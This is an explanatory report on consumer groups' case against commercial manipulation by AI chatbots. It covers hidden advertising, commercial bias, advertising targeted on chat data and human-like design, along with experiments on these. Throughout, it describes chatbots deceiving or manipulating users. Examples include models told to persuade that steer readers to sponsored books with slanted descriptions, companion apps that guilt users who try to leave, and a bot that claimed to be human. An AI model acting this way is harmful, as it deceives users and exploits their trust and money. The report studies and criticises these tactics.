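# Consumer advocacy groups' case against commercial manipulation by generative AI chatbots

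## The reports of 2023 and the call for investigations

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months Microsoft, Google and Snapchat had built similar chatbots into products that millions of people already used. During 2023, consumer organisations in Europe and the United States began to argue that companies could turn chatbots into an unusually effective way of selling. A company could slip advertising into answers, steer recommendations towards products it earns money from, or exploit the trust people place in a machine that writes like a person. The organisations wanted regulators to investigate at once under existing laws.

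Four organisations produced the main texts. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) is an independent, publicly funded body that represents consumers. It cannot issue fines, which in Norway is the role of a separate Consumer Authority. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is a federation that lobbies the EU institutions on behalf of national consumer groups, including the Norwegian council. It had 46 member organisations from 32 countries, according to Foo (2023) in *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others*.

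The other two groups are American. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a non-profit research and advocacy centre in Washington. Its work on AI grew out of privacy law, so it represents the public's interest in privacy more than shoppers. Public Citizen is a non-profit consumer group that lobbies, goes to court and publishes research on subjects from product safety to campaign finance. Its research director, Rick Claypool, wrote its report on chatbots, *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), which puts the group's following at more than 500,000 members and supporters.

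### How a chatbot produces text, and which company answers for it

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical system that a company trains on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Training adjusts the model until it can predict which words are likely to come next. To write a reply, the model adds a likely next word to the text so far and repeats this step until the reply is complete. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023) gives the example of a model that may continue "I love…" with "you", "coffee" or "the rain", while a more sophisticated one, partway through a conversation about Italian cooking, will choose "pasta". The selection is partly random, so people who ask the same question can get different answers.

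Claypool adds that conversation is a genre of text, like the essay or the legal brief. A model trained on the many interviews, forum threads and social media exchanges on the internet can supply the missing half of a dialogue just as it can supply the next paragraph of an essay. It can therefore write a warm reply recommending a product without feeling any warmth or having an opinion of the product.

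Companies then train the model further for a particular use, and can decide much of how it talks at this stage. The Norwegian Consumer Council stressed that developers can include or leave out casual language, emojis and apparent feelings. The council called its account a snapshot, written between February and May 2023, and the comparison with predictive text on a phone understates what later models can do. But users still see only the finished answer, not the training or instructions that shaped it.

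The company that trains a model is often not the company whose name is on the product. The Norwegian Consumer Council described a chain of five actors: whoever assembles the data, the developer of the basic model, a downstream developer who adapts it, the deployer, and the end user. The commercial argument mainly concerns the developer of the basic model and the deployer, which is the company that puts the model into a product or service for consumers. OpenAI is both in the case of ChatGPT, and so was Google with its chatbot Bard, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Snapchat's My AI both ran on OpenAI's technology. The roles are split largely because of cost. Claypool points out that only a small number of corporations and well-funded laboratories can afford to build a large model from scratch, while a great many businesses can afford to adapt one, including a hamburger chain that wants to automate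 drive-through orders.

When one company develops a chatbot's model and another deploys it, it is harder to find out why the chatbot favours one product over another. The Norwegian Consumer Council gave the example of Klarna, a bank and shopping service that had announced plans to build ChatGPT into its product recommendations. If the recommendations were skewed, Klarna might not know enough about the model to explain them, and OpenAI might know little about how Klarna was using it. The council concluded that consumers and enforcement agencies would need data on how the system affected people, and that they could not get it without OpenAI's cooperation.

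That is persuasive for an unintended bias but less so for a deliberate one. A deployer that instructs a chatbot to favour its own partners knows it has done so, and an investigator could begin by asking for the instructions.

### From March to September 2023

BEUC made the first call for an investigation on 30 March, in *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023). It was responding to a complaint about OpenAI's model GPT-4 that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US civil society group, had filed that day with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Fortune (2023) noted that the complaint came a day after an open letter demanding a six-month moratorium on next-generation AI systems, and that the Center had already said it would urge the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT until safeguards were in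 place.

BEUC asked EU and national authorities to open investigations, arguing that the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would not apply for years and that consumers would have too little protection until then. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, spoke of growing concern that chatbots might "deceive and manipulate people", but BEUC's statement gave no example of a company using a chatbot this way to sell something.

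BEUC then wrote to the Consumer Safety Network, which brings together the authorities responsible for product safety, on 12 April, and to the network of authorities that enforce consumer protection law on 21 April. Advertising now entered the argument, though indirectly. Foo reported that BEUC was worried that chatbots produce content which looks reliable but is often wrong, that this can mislead consumers and result in deceptive advertising, and that children and younger people are more exposed. This concern was about convincing errors rather than companies paying for favourable answers, which later reports addressed more directly. BEUC asked the consumer protection authorities to find out where such systems were already present in consumer markets, what risks they posed and what remedies were available. It asked the safety authorities to exchange information and conduct their own investigation.

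In May, EPIC published *Generating Harms: Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2023). The report, labelled "version 1", catalogues documented and anticipated harms as of 15 May and addresses most of its proposals to the US Congress and the FTC.

The largest event was the coordinated action of 20 June, when the Norwegian Consumer Council published *Ghost in the machine* and consumer groups across Europe used it to press their own governments. According to the Associated Press' *Europe, US urged to investigate the type of AI that powers systems* (2023), the groups wrote to national consumer, data protection, competition and product safety authorities. The date was well chosen, since the European Parliament had agreed its position on the AI Act only six days before. In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report* (2023), its director of digital policy,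 Finn Myrstad, argued that people were already using the technology and that national authorities should fill the gap with enforcement until the Act applied.

Accounts of who took part differ. The fullest list is in a note to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023), and it runs as follows:

| Country | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic | dTest |
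| Denmark | Forbrugerrådet Tænk |
| Greece | EKPIZO and KEPKA |
| Iceland | Neytendasamtökin |
| Italy | Adiconsum |
| Latvia | Latvijas Patērētāju interešu aizstāvības asociācija |
| Malta | Ghaqda tal-Konsumaturi |
| Netherlands | Consumentenbond |
| North Macedonia | Organizacija na potrosuvacite na Makedonija |
| Norway | Forbrukerrådet |
| Slovenia | ZPS |
| Spain | CECU |
| Sweden | Sveriges Konsumenter |

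BEUC's press release lists 14 organisations from 13 countries, although it opens by referring to groups from 14 countries. France probably accounts for the difference, since BEUC adds that UFC-Que Choisir supported the action with an article warning French consumers. The Associated Press reported 13 groups. The Norwegian Consumer Council counted itself and 14 others, but its list omits KEPKA and includes the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and a transatlantic coalition. Both 13 and 14 can be right, depending on whether one counts letters, organisations or countries. The campaign also included groups from Norway, Iceland and North Macedonia, which are outside the EU.

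The coalition was the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), which joins consumer organisations from North America and Europe. It wrote to President Biden the same day, asking his administration for immediate action and calling on regulators on both sides of the Atlantic to apply existing laws (TACD, 2023). TACD's *Generative AI threatens consumer rights* also demanded new rules where these laws left gaps.

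Public Citizen's report came last, on 26 September. By then Microsoft and Google had announced advertising in their chatbots, and Snapchat had said it would use what people told My AI to refine its advertising. Claypool could therefore write about these business plans, whereas BEUC had expressed a general unease in March.

### How much of each report is about selling

These documents all cover much besides commerce. The word "manipulation" in their headings is also a little misleading, because the groups used it more loosely than its narrow sense. In that sense, manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a weakness or a false impression rather than by giving a person reasons.

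The chapter on manipulation fills seven pages of the Norwegian report, which has more than sixty. It opens by discussing factual errors, on the ground that poor data and poor models can "mislead or manipulate" people even when nobody means them to. A chatbot that invents a source misleads its reader, but this is not manipulation in the narrow sense unless the error serves a purpose. Another large part of the chapter covers deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or voices of real people), disinformation and the labelling of AI-made content. The commercial case gets a little over two pages on chatbots that imitate people and one page on advertising and the personal data that users reveal in conversation. Elsewhere in the report, the Norwegian Consumer Council raised the possibility that a shopping assistant might favour its owner's products, and in the legal chapter it considered how EU consumer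 law would treat such conduct. These short but specific passages set out most of the argument about hidden advertising that later writers had to test.

Despite its title, EPIC's chapter "Turbocharging Information Manipulation" has less on commercial manipulation by chatbots. Fergusson and colleagues divided it into scams, disinformation, misinformation, cybersecurity threats, and "clickbait and surveillance advertising". Surveillance advertising targets people using personal data collected about them. The part on clickbait and advertising is a single paragraph about websites that use AI to churn out articles for search traffic. One of the chapter's examples is the technology site CNET, which used an AI tool to write 77 stories designed to rank well in Google searches and bring in advertising revenue, and had to correct 41 of them.

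A reader of such an article gets bad information surrounded by advertisements, which is a real harm but a different one from a chatbot steering a buyer. EPIC's stronger contribution was its call for a federal privacy law to limit the use of personal information for profiling people and targeting them with advertisements. Its staff later came closer to Public Citizen's subject. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) objected to describing generative AI as though it could learn, think or decide, because such language worsens the harms the technology causes. They criticized the way people talk about the products more than the way companies design them.

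Only Public Citizen made commerce its main subject. The first of the three parts of Claypool's report explains why businesses build chatbots that seem human, drawing on market research, investors' statements and companies' advertising plans. The second part sorts the resulting deceptions into six kinds, and the third proposes remedies. *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous*, Public Citizen's summary for the press, makes ten recommendations, the first of which is a ban on "counterfeit humans" in commercial transactions. But Claypool also wrote about loneliness, a Belgian man who killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and a plot to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. These cases suggest how strongly a chatbot can influence someone, but they are not evidence that anyone used that influence to make a sale.

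The groups' case against commercial manipulation rests on two claims. The first is that a business can hide commercial influence in a chatbot's answer, where users who expect information cannot easily notice it. The second is that human-like design leads users to trust chatbots, and sellers can exploit that trust. The Norwegian Consumer Council and Public Citizen made both claims explicitly. BEUC's June summary of the Norwegian findings emphasised the second, describing chatbots that use emotive language to make people feel guilty or persuade them to pay for something. EPIC's chapter on information manipulation comes close only to the first.

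In 2023 both claims were largely predictions. The Norwegian Consumer Council itself noted that generative AI had so far reached the public with almost no advertising. Either claim could also be true without the other. An impersonal chatbot could include unlabelled paid recommendations, and a company could label every advertisement yet design a companion chatbot that pressures lonely people to spend money.

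## Hidden advertising, commercial bias and the use of chat data

The argument that companies can hide commercial influence in a chatbot's answer depends on two premises, that people rely on chatbots for facts and that a chatbot answers in a single voice, without the separate advertising slots of a search page. If both are true, content that someone has paid for, or that suits the company running the chatbot, can pass for neutral advice.

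The Norwegian Consumer Council compared chatbots with search engines. A search page offers many results to choose from, but a chatbot that replaces it may offer only one. If a consumer asked which coffee machine would suit them best, the council noted, a shopping platform could make its own preferred machine the only or main suggestion. The council also discussed the advertising that Microsoft had announced for its Bing chatbot in March 2023 and Google for its AI products that May. It argued that advertising in a chatbot's answers may mislead people who depend on the chatbot for accurate information.

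Chatbot advertising differs from search advertising in degree. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) acknowledges that many people already struggle to recognise advertisements online. But people can at least scroll past a sponsored search result or install software that blocks it. In a conversation, the model that answers the question also picks the products and the words that describe them. It can favour one coffee machine without saying anything false, by praising it and mentioning only that another is noisy.

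### Five kinds of commercial influence

Hidden advertising is paid promotion that is not clearly identified to the user as paid. Undisclosed commercial bias is broader. It covers any slant in a chatbot's answers that serves the business interests of the developer, the deployer or a third party without the user being told, whether or not anyone paid for it.

The Norwegian Consumer Council wanted the law to require deployers to disclose how the commercial interests of any of these parties influence a chatbot's output. It considered this particularly relevant when the output informs a consumer's choice. The content of the disclosure would depend on how those interests influence the output.

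Suppose a chatbot answers the question about coffee machines and a labelled advertisement for one appears underneath. This is not hidden advertising as long as people notice and understand the label. If the advertiser had no effect on the answer, the deployer has little else to disclose. But if the payment also bought the machine a better place in the answer, labelling only the advertisement would not meet the council's demand.

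A paid mention within the answer itself is harder to spot. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, parodied the idea in a Super Bowl commercial in February 2026. The Star's *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* (2026) describes the commercial, in which a man asks an AI for advice and gets a relevant answer with a plug for a dating site forced into it. Without a clear label, such a mention is hidden advertising. The council would probably not accept a general notice that answers may contain promotions either, since it wanted deployers to disclose how the content is influenced.

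A shop's assistant may recommend the shop's own brand without anyone paying for the mention. Customers expect a shop to promote its goods, so this bias is less surprising than it would be in a general chatbot. But when an assistant offers to find the best product for their needs, they may not expect it to rank the house brand above a better one. The groups' demand for disclosure covers this bias because the commercial interest belongs to the company deploying the assistant.

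People have less reason to be suspicious when a general assistant favours its maker's products. Someone who asks Microsoft's Copilot to compare word processors may not consider that Microsoft sells one. The council's demand covers developers' interests, but it requires the deployer to disclose them. A deployer that uses another company's model, as Klarna planned to, may not know about the bias, so disclosure would work only if the developer had to tell the deployer what it knew.

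Finally, a model may favour a brand only because the brand appears often, or is described favourably, in the training data. The brand benefits and the customer gets skewed advice, but the bias may not come from any commercial interest, so the demand would not clearly apply. It would apply more plausibly if a brand published text to influence what models learn, or if a developer discovered the bias and kept it because it was profitable.

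In each case the council asked for disclosure, which would not forbid the steering. A shop could disclose that its assistant is biased towards the house brand and keep recommending it. The council did not think disclosure was sufficient. Elsewhere in its report, it called on lawmakers to ban certain manipulative techniques and wrote that transparency measures should supplement other measures and never shift responsibility onto consumers. Later experiments suggest this caution was justified.

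### Whether people notice, and whether labels help

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and inserted product recommendations into its replies. They told their 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each participant used either OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or its stronger GPT-4o, and saw no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or advertisements with a "Sponsored" button. Participants completed tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes.

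The chatbot mentioned advertised products almost eight times per conversation on average. Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of those who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions". About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" button said they had not noticed it, and no more than four clicked on it. Several participants instead asked the chatbot to stop promoting things, and GPT-4o handled these requests better than GPT-3.5.

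Participants who used GPT-4o rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none. Some mistook links to advertisers for references. Ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled, and once the researchers brought up advertising, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive. The differences in ratings are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. The finding that participants failed to notice the advertising is more convincing, because the chatbot advertised in every reply where a product was even remotely relevant, which should have made the promotion easier to detect.

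Tang and colleagues did not measure what people would buy, but Salvi and colleagues came closer to doing so in two preregistered experiments (they had published their plans in advance). They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants believed they would receive it. The researchers had randomly marked one in five of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models from different developers.

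| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

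The detection score is the percentage of books named as promoted that were actually sponsored, calculated for each participant and then averaged. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

Random choice would have led about 20% of participants to a sponsored book. Listing sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot was small enough to be chance. The large effect appeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade. This qualifies the second premise, because switching from a search page to a conversation gave sellers little extra power by itself. The study does not fully test the premise, however, because the chatbot displayed several books side by side and the council was worried about a single answer.

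The models promoted sponsored books partly by neglecting the alternatives. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and were much more likely to attach caveats to the unsponsored books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the models did more of this, but the researchers did not vary the techniques separately, so they could not establish that the techniques caused those choices. Outright false claims were rare, but the uneven treatment still fits the narrow sense of manipulation because it gives the reader a false impression of an even-handed comparison. Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion group reported noticing any bias.

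The warning and labels helped people identify the promoted books but did not clearly change what they chose. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit. In some conversations, the models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

It is less clear how much these participants lost. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. After learning which books were sponsored, about another 5% of participants in the persuasion groups gave theirs up, while the search group barely changed, so most of those who had kept a book still chose to keep it. But the books cost ten dollars or less, and the result may not apply to a larger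 purchase such as a loan or an insurance policy.

The wording of a disclosure may matter more than its presence. In a British experiment in July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a label saying "AI-generated" with a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade, and found that disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. The experiment was not about shopping. By contrast, a warning in the book study that the chatbot would promote certain products had no clear effect. The difference in subject or wording might explain the different results.

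An advertisement's position also affects how people judge a chatbot's answer. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it in 258 conversations. People then compared the versions in pairs, with and without a sponsorship label, producing 18,576 judgments. They tended to prefer versions in which the advertisement was less visible, and labelling shifted their preference towards placing it at the end. A company therefore has some reason to keep advertisements out of the middle of an answer if it labels them, and less reason if it doesn't. The study measured layout preferences and doesn't show how people would spend money.

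None of these experiments shows whether models favour their makers' products, or what they would recommend without instructions to promote something. Both Tang and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues picked the products at random and told the models to promote them. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, which suggests that a deployer could get any of them to steer customers.

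### Conversations as a source of advertising data

The Norwegian Consumer Council feared that chatbots would draw personal details out of users and that companies would use those details to target advertisements or manipulate people into buying. Someone shopping for shoes, for example, might type three words into a search engine but tell a chatbot that they have taken up running after a divorce and are short of money. The council thought children and lonely people were especially likely to confide in a chatbot with a human-like design.

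Snapchat's My AI was one of its examples, because the chatbot explicitly invites people to share information about themselves. Snapchat first offered My AI to paying subscribers and within a few months to all users, many of them minors. The company was also introducing restaurant and recipe recommendations. Someone who asks My AI where to eat reveals an interest that restaurants would pay to know about, and Snapchat had said it would use such conversations to refine its advertising.

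The council argued that generative AI would let companies tailor the content of surveillance advertising to particular groups, as well as choose who sees it. It said companies could then test different versions to find the most effective. EPIC's report lists loss of autonomy among the harms of generative AI. This kind of targeting is an example, because customers cannot easily resist an appeal to a weakness if they don't know the seller has learned of it.

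Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. The chatbot built by Tang and colleagues inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from half an hour or less of conversation. But the experiment did not compare targeted with untargeted advertisements, so it cannot show that the profiles made anyone more likely to buy.

### Chatbot advertising in 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. In August it announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that it would extend them to 31 European countries, including Norway. *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* later put the total at more than 40 countries. Only people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see the advertisements. OpenAI says it does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or next to conversations about health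 or politics.

The advertisements normally appear below the answer, with a label. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) found a similar layout in Microsoft's Copilot, where the label reads "sponsored". Copilot had advertisements before ChatGPT did, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Google announced advertisements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, in October 2024. In response, the campaign group Privacy International published *From chatbots to adbots*, which considered whether the advertising industry would move into chatbots next.

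Other companies have avoided advertising. Anthropic promised in a 2026 campaign that Claude would not carry advertisements, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, has backed away from them, according to the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*.

OpenAI uses conversations to choose advertisements. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, the system considers the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, can also draw on past chats and ChatGPT's saved memory. Advertisers can supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products might be relevant, according to OpenAI's guide for them. People who turn personalisation off still see advertisements based on what they are discussing. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

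In January, before ChatGPT carried any advertisements, the US senator Ed Markey (2026) warned OpenAI in a letter that advertising in the chatbot could deceive people, exploit their emotional connection with it and undermine their privacy. He also wrote to the heads of six other technology companies, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

OpenAI replies in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising pays for free and low-cost access and does not influence the answers. A separate system selects the advertisements, and by default ChatGPT cannot see them. In March the company added that the trial had not affected its measures of consumer trust.

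The cost of running a free service is a good reason to sell advertising, but a weaker reason to select advertisements using people's past conversations, since OpenAI also shows advertisements to users who have turned personalisation off. People on the Free plan can avoid advertisements altogether if they accept fewer messages and features.

The claim that answers stay independent of advertising matters more. If it is true, ChatGPT's advertising avoids the practice that had such a large effect in the book experiment, where the model itself did the selling. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives as a possible safeguard, and OpenAI says it has already separated advertisements from answers. Adblock Plus, which makes ad-blocking software and has no obvious reason to favor OpenAI, provides a little outside support. It found in its own tests that an answer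 sometimes recommends a competitor of the brand advertised beneath it.

But a few tests cannot rule out a subtle bias, and the financial incentive to introduce one will grow with advertising revenue. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how people could trust the answers if a company trained its model to earn money from advertising. OpenAI says it does not let advertising shape the answers, but outsiders would need access to the model's training and instructions to confirm this. Its specific assurances also concern advertisers, and keeping advertisers away from the answers would not stop a model from favouring OpenAI's own products.

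Steady trust is weak evidence that people are not being influenced, and it does not prove that advertising is harmless. OpenAI's announcement gave no figures, and in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people trusted a chatbot full of unlabelled advertisements largely because they had not recognised the advertisements. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT's advertisements are labelled and separate.

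OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers is also narrower than it may sound. It prevents a shoe company from reading someone's chats, but the Norwegian Consumer Council was also worried about chatbot companies themselves using chats to sell things. OpenAI does this whenever it picks an advertisement based on what a person has told ChatGPT.

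## How human-like design could be used to manipulate customers

A company can profit from the way its chatbot talks even if it keeps advertisers out of the chatbot's answers. The consumer groups worried that customers might mistake a chatbot for a human, or might respond to its charm even when they know it is a machine.

Some companies passed chatbots off as people well before ChatGPT. Claypool describes "Brenda", a chatbot that a real-estate business used in 2019 to manage sales for thousands of American properties. If customers questioned it, it replied "I'm real!", and the company told the employees who supervised it never to reveal that it was a bot. A clear label would have ended this deception, and since 2019 California law has required bots in commercial transactions to disclose what they are.

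Both groups were more concerned about influence over people who already know they are talking to a machine, because a label saying "this is AI" would not stop it. The Norwegian Consumer Council argued that people attribute intentions to anything that writes like a person, even when they know better. A company could therefore disclose that its chatbot is AI and still use its human-like design to manipulate customers. Claypool considered the California law too weak for the same reason.

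### From a friendly manner to a sale

Claypool's argument begins with the human tendency to treat things that talk as people. In the 1960s, MIT professor Joseph Weizenbaum built a simple scripted chatbot called ELIZA and was disturbed by how quickly people formed a relationship with it. Claypool lists design features that companies can use to strengthen this tendency, including the word "I", a chat window like the one people use to message friends, an "um" or a pause, a realistic voice or face, emojis, opinions and personal anecdotes.

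Claypool points out that developers already pay contractors to make their models less likely to produce abusive text, and could also make them less human-like. Google, for example, avoided the word "I" on its AI search page. Other companies may choose a more human-like design because people like and trust such chatbots more and spend longer with them, and companies can make money from that trust and attention. Reuters reported that Microsoft expected more human responses from its Bing chatbot to attract more users and therefore more advertisers. This establishes a motive, but doesn't show that the more human responses led people to buy anything.

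Claypool describes six kinds of deception, with several examples from commerce. Users may believe that a chatbot is a real person, underestimate what it can do (such as judging their mood from their voice), or think it is self-aware. They may also believe it has emotions or a personality, accept it as a substitute for human company, or trust it as they would a knowledgeable professional.

Fast-food chains were testing chatbots that take drive-through orders. The head of Presto Voice, which makes one, boasted that it "upsells in every order" and increases the average bill. Claypool says such a bot can also remember a customer's previous orders and push extras more persistently than a low-paid worker would. But offering someone a larger drink is not manipulation in the narrow sense, and a touchscreen could make the same offer every time. The human-like voice matters only if customers find it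 harder to refuse than a touchscreen, and the larger bills could come from asking every customer rather than from the voice.

The New Zealand company Soul Machines makes animated "digital humans" and promotes them for fields such as cosmetics, real estate and personal finance. One of them, Yumi, represents the skincare brand SK-II. Claypool feared that companies could give such avatars large amounts of personal data and let them adapt their appearance and words to each customer. This was a prediction, and the example of Yumi does not show that avatars could already do this.

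The commercial incentive is most direct when a company charges by the minute for a companion chatbot. CarynAI, an imitation of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, cost $1 a minute and came with a promise to help "cure loneliness". According to Claypool, it took more than $100,000 in its first week, and Marjorie said some fans had spent thousands of dollars within days. Every extra minute of conversation brings in money, so the company does not have to steer users towards another purchase. The deployer of a free companion that carries advertising has a different incentive, to build trust before the sales pitch.

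The Norwegian Consumer Council's main example was Replika, an app that simulates a partner, often in romantic or erotic conversations. It tells users it loves them, recalls earlier conversations and appears sad if they rarely open it. It also sells new personalities, "selfies" and even a virtual marriage for small payments. The council called this combination highly manipulative because it puts users under emotional and commercial pressure at once.

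Replika's makers never pretended that it was human, so it is a good test of whether knowing that a chatbot is software protects people. When the company restricted the app in 2023, after the Italian data protection authority intervened, many users were heartbroken. Their grief is strong evidence that they had become attached to something they knew was software, but weaker evidence that this attachment led them to buy paid extras. Some may have bought the extras simply because they enjoyed them.

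### What researchers have measured

Claypool based the claim that people respond socially to machines on a 2000 paper by researchers at Harvard and Stanford. Participants used a computer and then evaluated it. Those who typed their evaluation into the same computer were significantly more positive than those who used a different computer or wrote on paper, as though they wanted to spare its feelings. Afterwards they firmly denied believing that computers have feelings.

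This supports the idea that knowing a computer is a machine does not prevent people from responding to it socially. But people were polite to a computer with none of a modern chatbot's fluency, so the groups may find that banning emojis or the word "I" leaves much of that response intact.

Claypool also cites research on the design features themselves. In a 2014 study, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features, including a voice, although the voice did not improve its driving. A review of market research reported that human-like design makes people more likely to intend to buy and to comply with a chatbot's requests. This finding comes closest to the commercial claim, but people who intend to buy something may not do so, and most of the market research predates chatbots like ChatGPT.

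Claypool also cited a 2023 study in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. Participants were twice as likely to argue for the side their assistant favoured, and in later surveys their opinions tended to match its bias.

The result is worrying for anyone who uses a biased assistant, but it fits the argument about undisclosed commercial bias better than the one about human-like design. According to Claypool, the assistant influenced people through the text it supplied for their essays, not through a personality or a show of emotion. Like the politeness experiment, the study did not measure purchases.

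*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested emotional tactics directly by examining what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user in 200 conversations with each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o announced that it was leaving and recorded the app's reply.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
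|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Typical replies tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye. The score for Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, supports the groups' point that companies can build a companion without these tactics. The audit can't establish why the other apps used them. A company might have trained its chatbot to keep users from leaving, or the model might have learned clingy dialogue from fiction.

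De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. They told 1,161 American adults to expect a 15-minute conversation with an AI companion, after which each participant sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. On average, people who received an ordinary farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages, while those told that the companion wanted to say "one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four manipulative replies, which included a plea not to leave and a description of grabbing the user's arm, also kept people longer.

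The researchers attributed the extra messages to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, though many still answered politely. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect did not depend on a long relationship.

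These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can influence people who know they are talking to one. But they do not isolate the effect of human-like design, because the chatbot sounded human in every condition. Even its ordinary farewell wished the user a calm and peaceful day.

They also measured time and messages, not spending. On a service that charges $1 a minute, the additional 82 seconds would cost more than a dollar, but people paying by the minute might leave sooner than participants who were paid to take part. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues measured choices but did not vary how human the chatbot seemed, so neither experiment tested whether human-like design leads to purchases.

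The risk of annoying customers discourages companies from using some of these tactics, but not the one that kept people longest, the "one more thing" reply. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how they would react. Begging and physical restraint made people more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

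Other 2026 publications list manipulative features without measuring their effects. The most systematic list comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington. Its paper *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) starts from hundreds of existing classifications of "dark patterns" (deceptive or manipulative design choices) and keeps 37 that could apply to chatbots, sorted into five groups. One group covers selling and includes high-pressure sales talk, bait-and-switch offers and unclear advertising.

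The 37 patterns are kinds of design rather than cases of harm. Joshi and colleagues describe the effects on users as hypothetical, but they give examples from real products. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* highlights one from a companion app called Cute AI, which gives departing users a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". An investigator could use the list to decide what to look for, but would still have to find out how often each pattern occurs and whether it costs anyone money.

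Public Citizen returned to the subject in January with *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), which is mainly about suicides and the dangers to children. These harms are much graver than an unwanted purchase, but they offer little evidence about selling. *Counterfeit Companionship* cites the audit by De Freitas and colleagues for its claim that companions discourage people from leaving, so the two publications should not count as independent evidence of this.

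Claypool adds useful material on attachment. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week show signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, about 0.15% of the 800 million weekly users it reported in 2025. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the old model protested, and the company brought it back for paying users. The Norwegian Consumer Council had warned in 2023 that a company could put an artificial friend behind a paywall after people had come to depend on it. Whether or not OpenAI planned this, the effect on attached users is much the same.

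The evidence on whether AI companions help lonely people is mixed, as Claypool acknowledges. In a Harvard Business School study, short daily conversations over a week temporarily relieved loneliness. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. Claypool takes this as a sign that heavy use worsens loneliness, but lonelier people may also use chatbots more.

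### Is simulated emotion always manipulative?

The Norwegian Consumer Council not only warned about misuse but also wrote that if a model generates content that simulates human emotion, "this is inherently manipulative". The reasoning is that the machine feels nothing, so every display of feeling gives a false impression. Claypool quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who similarly calls emotional AI "doubly deceptive" because it does not have the feeling it expresses and could not have any other.

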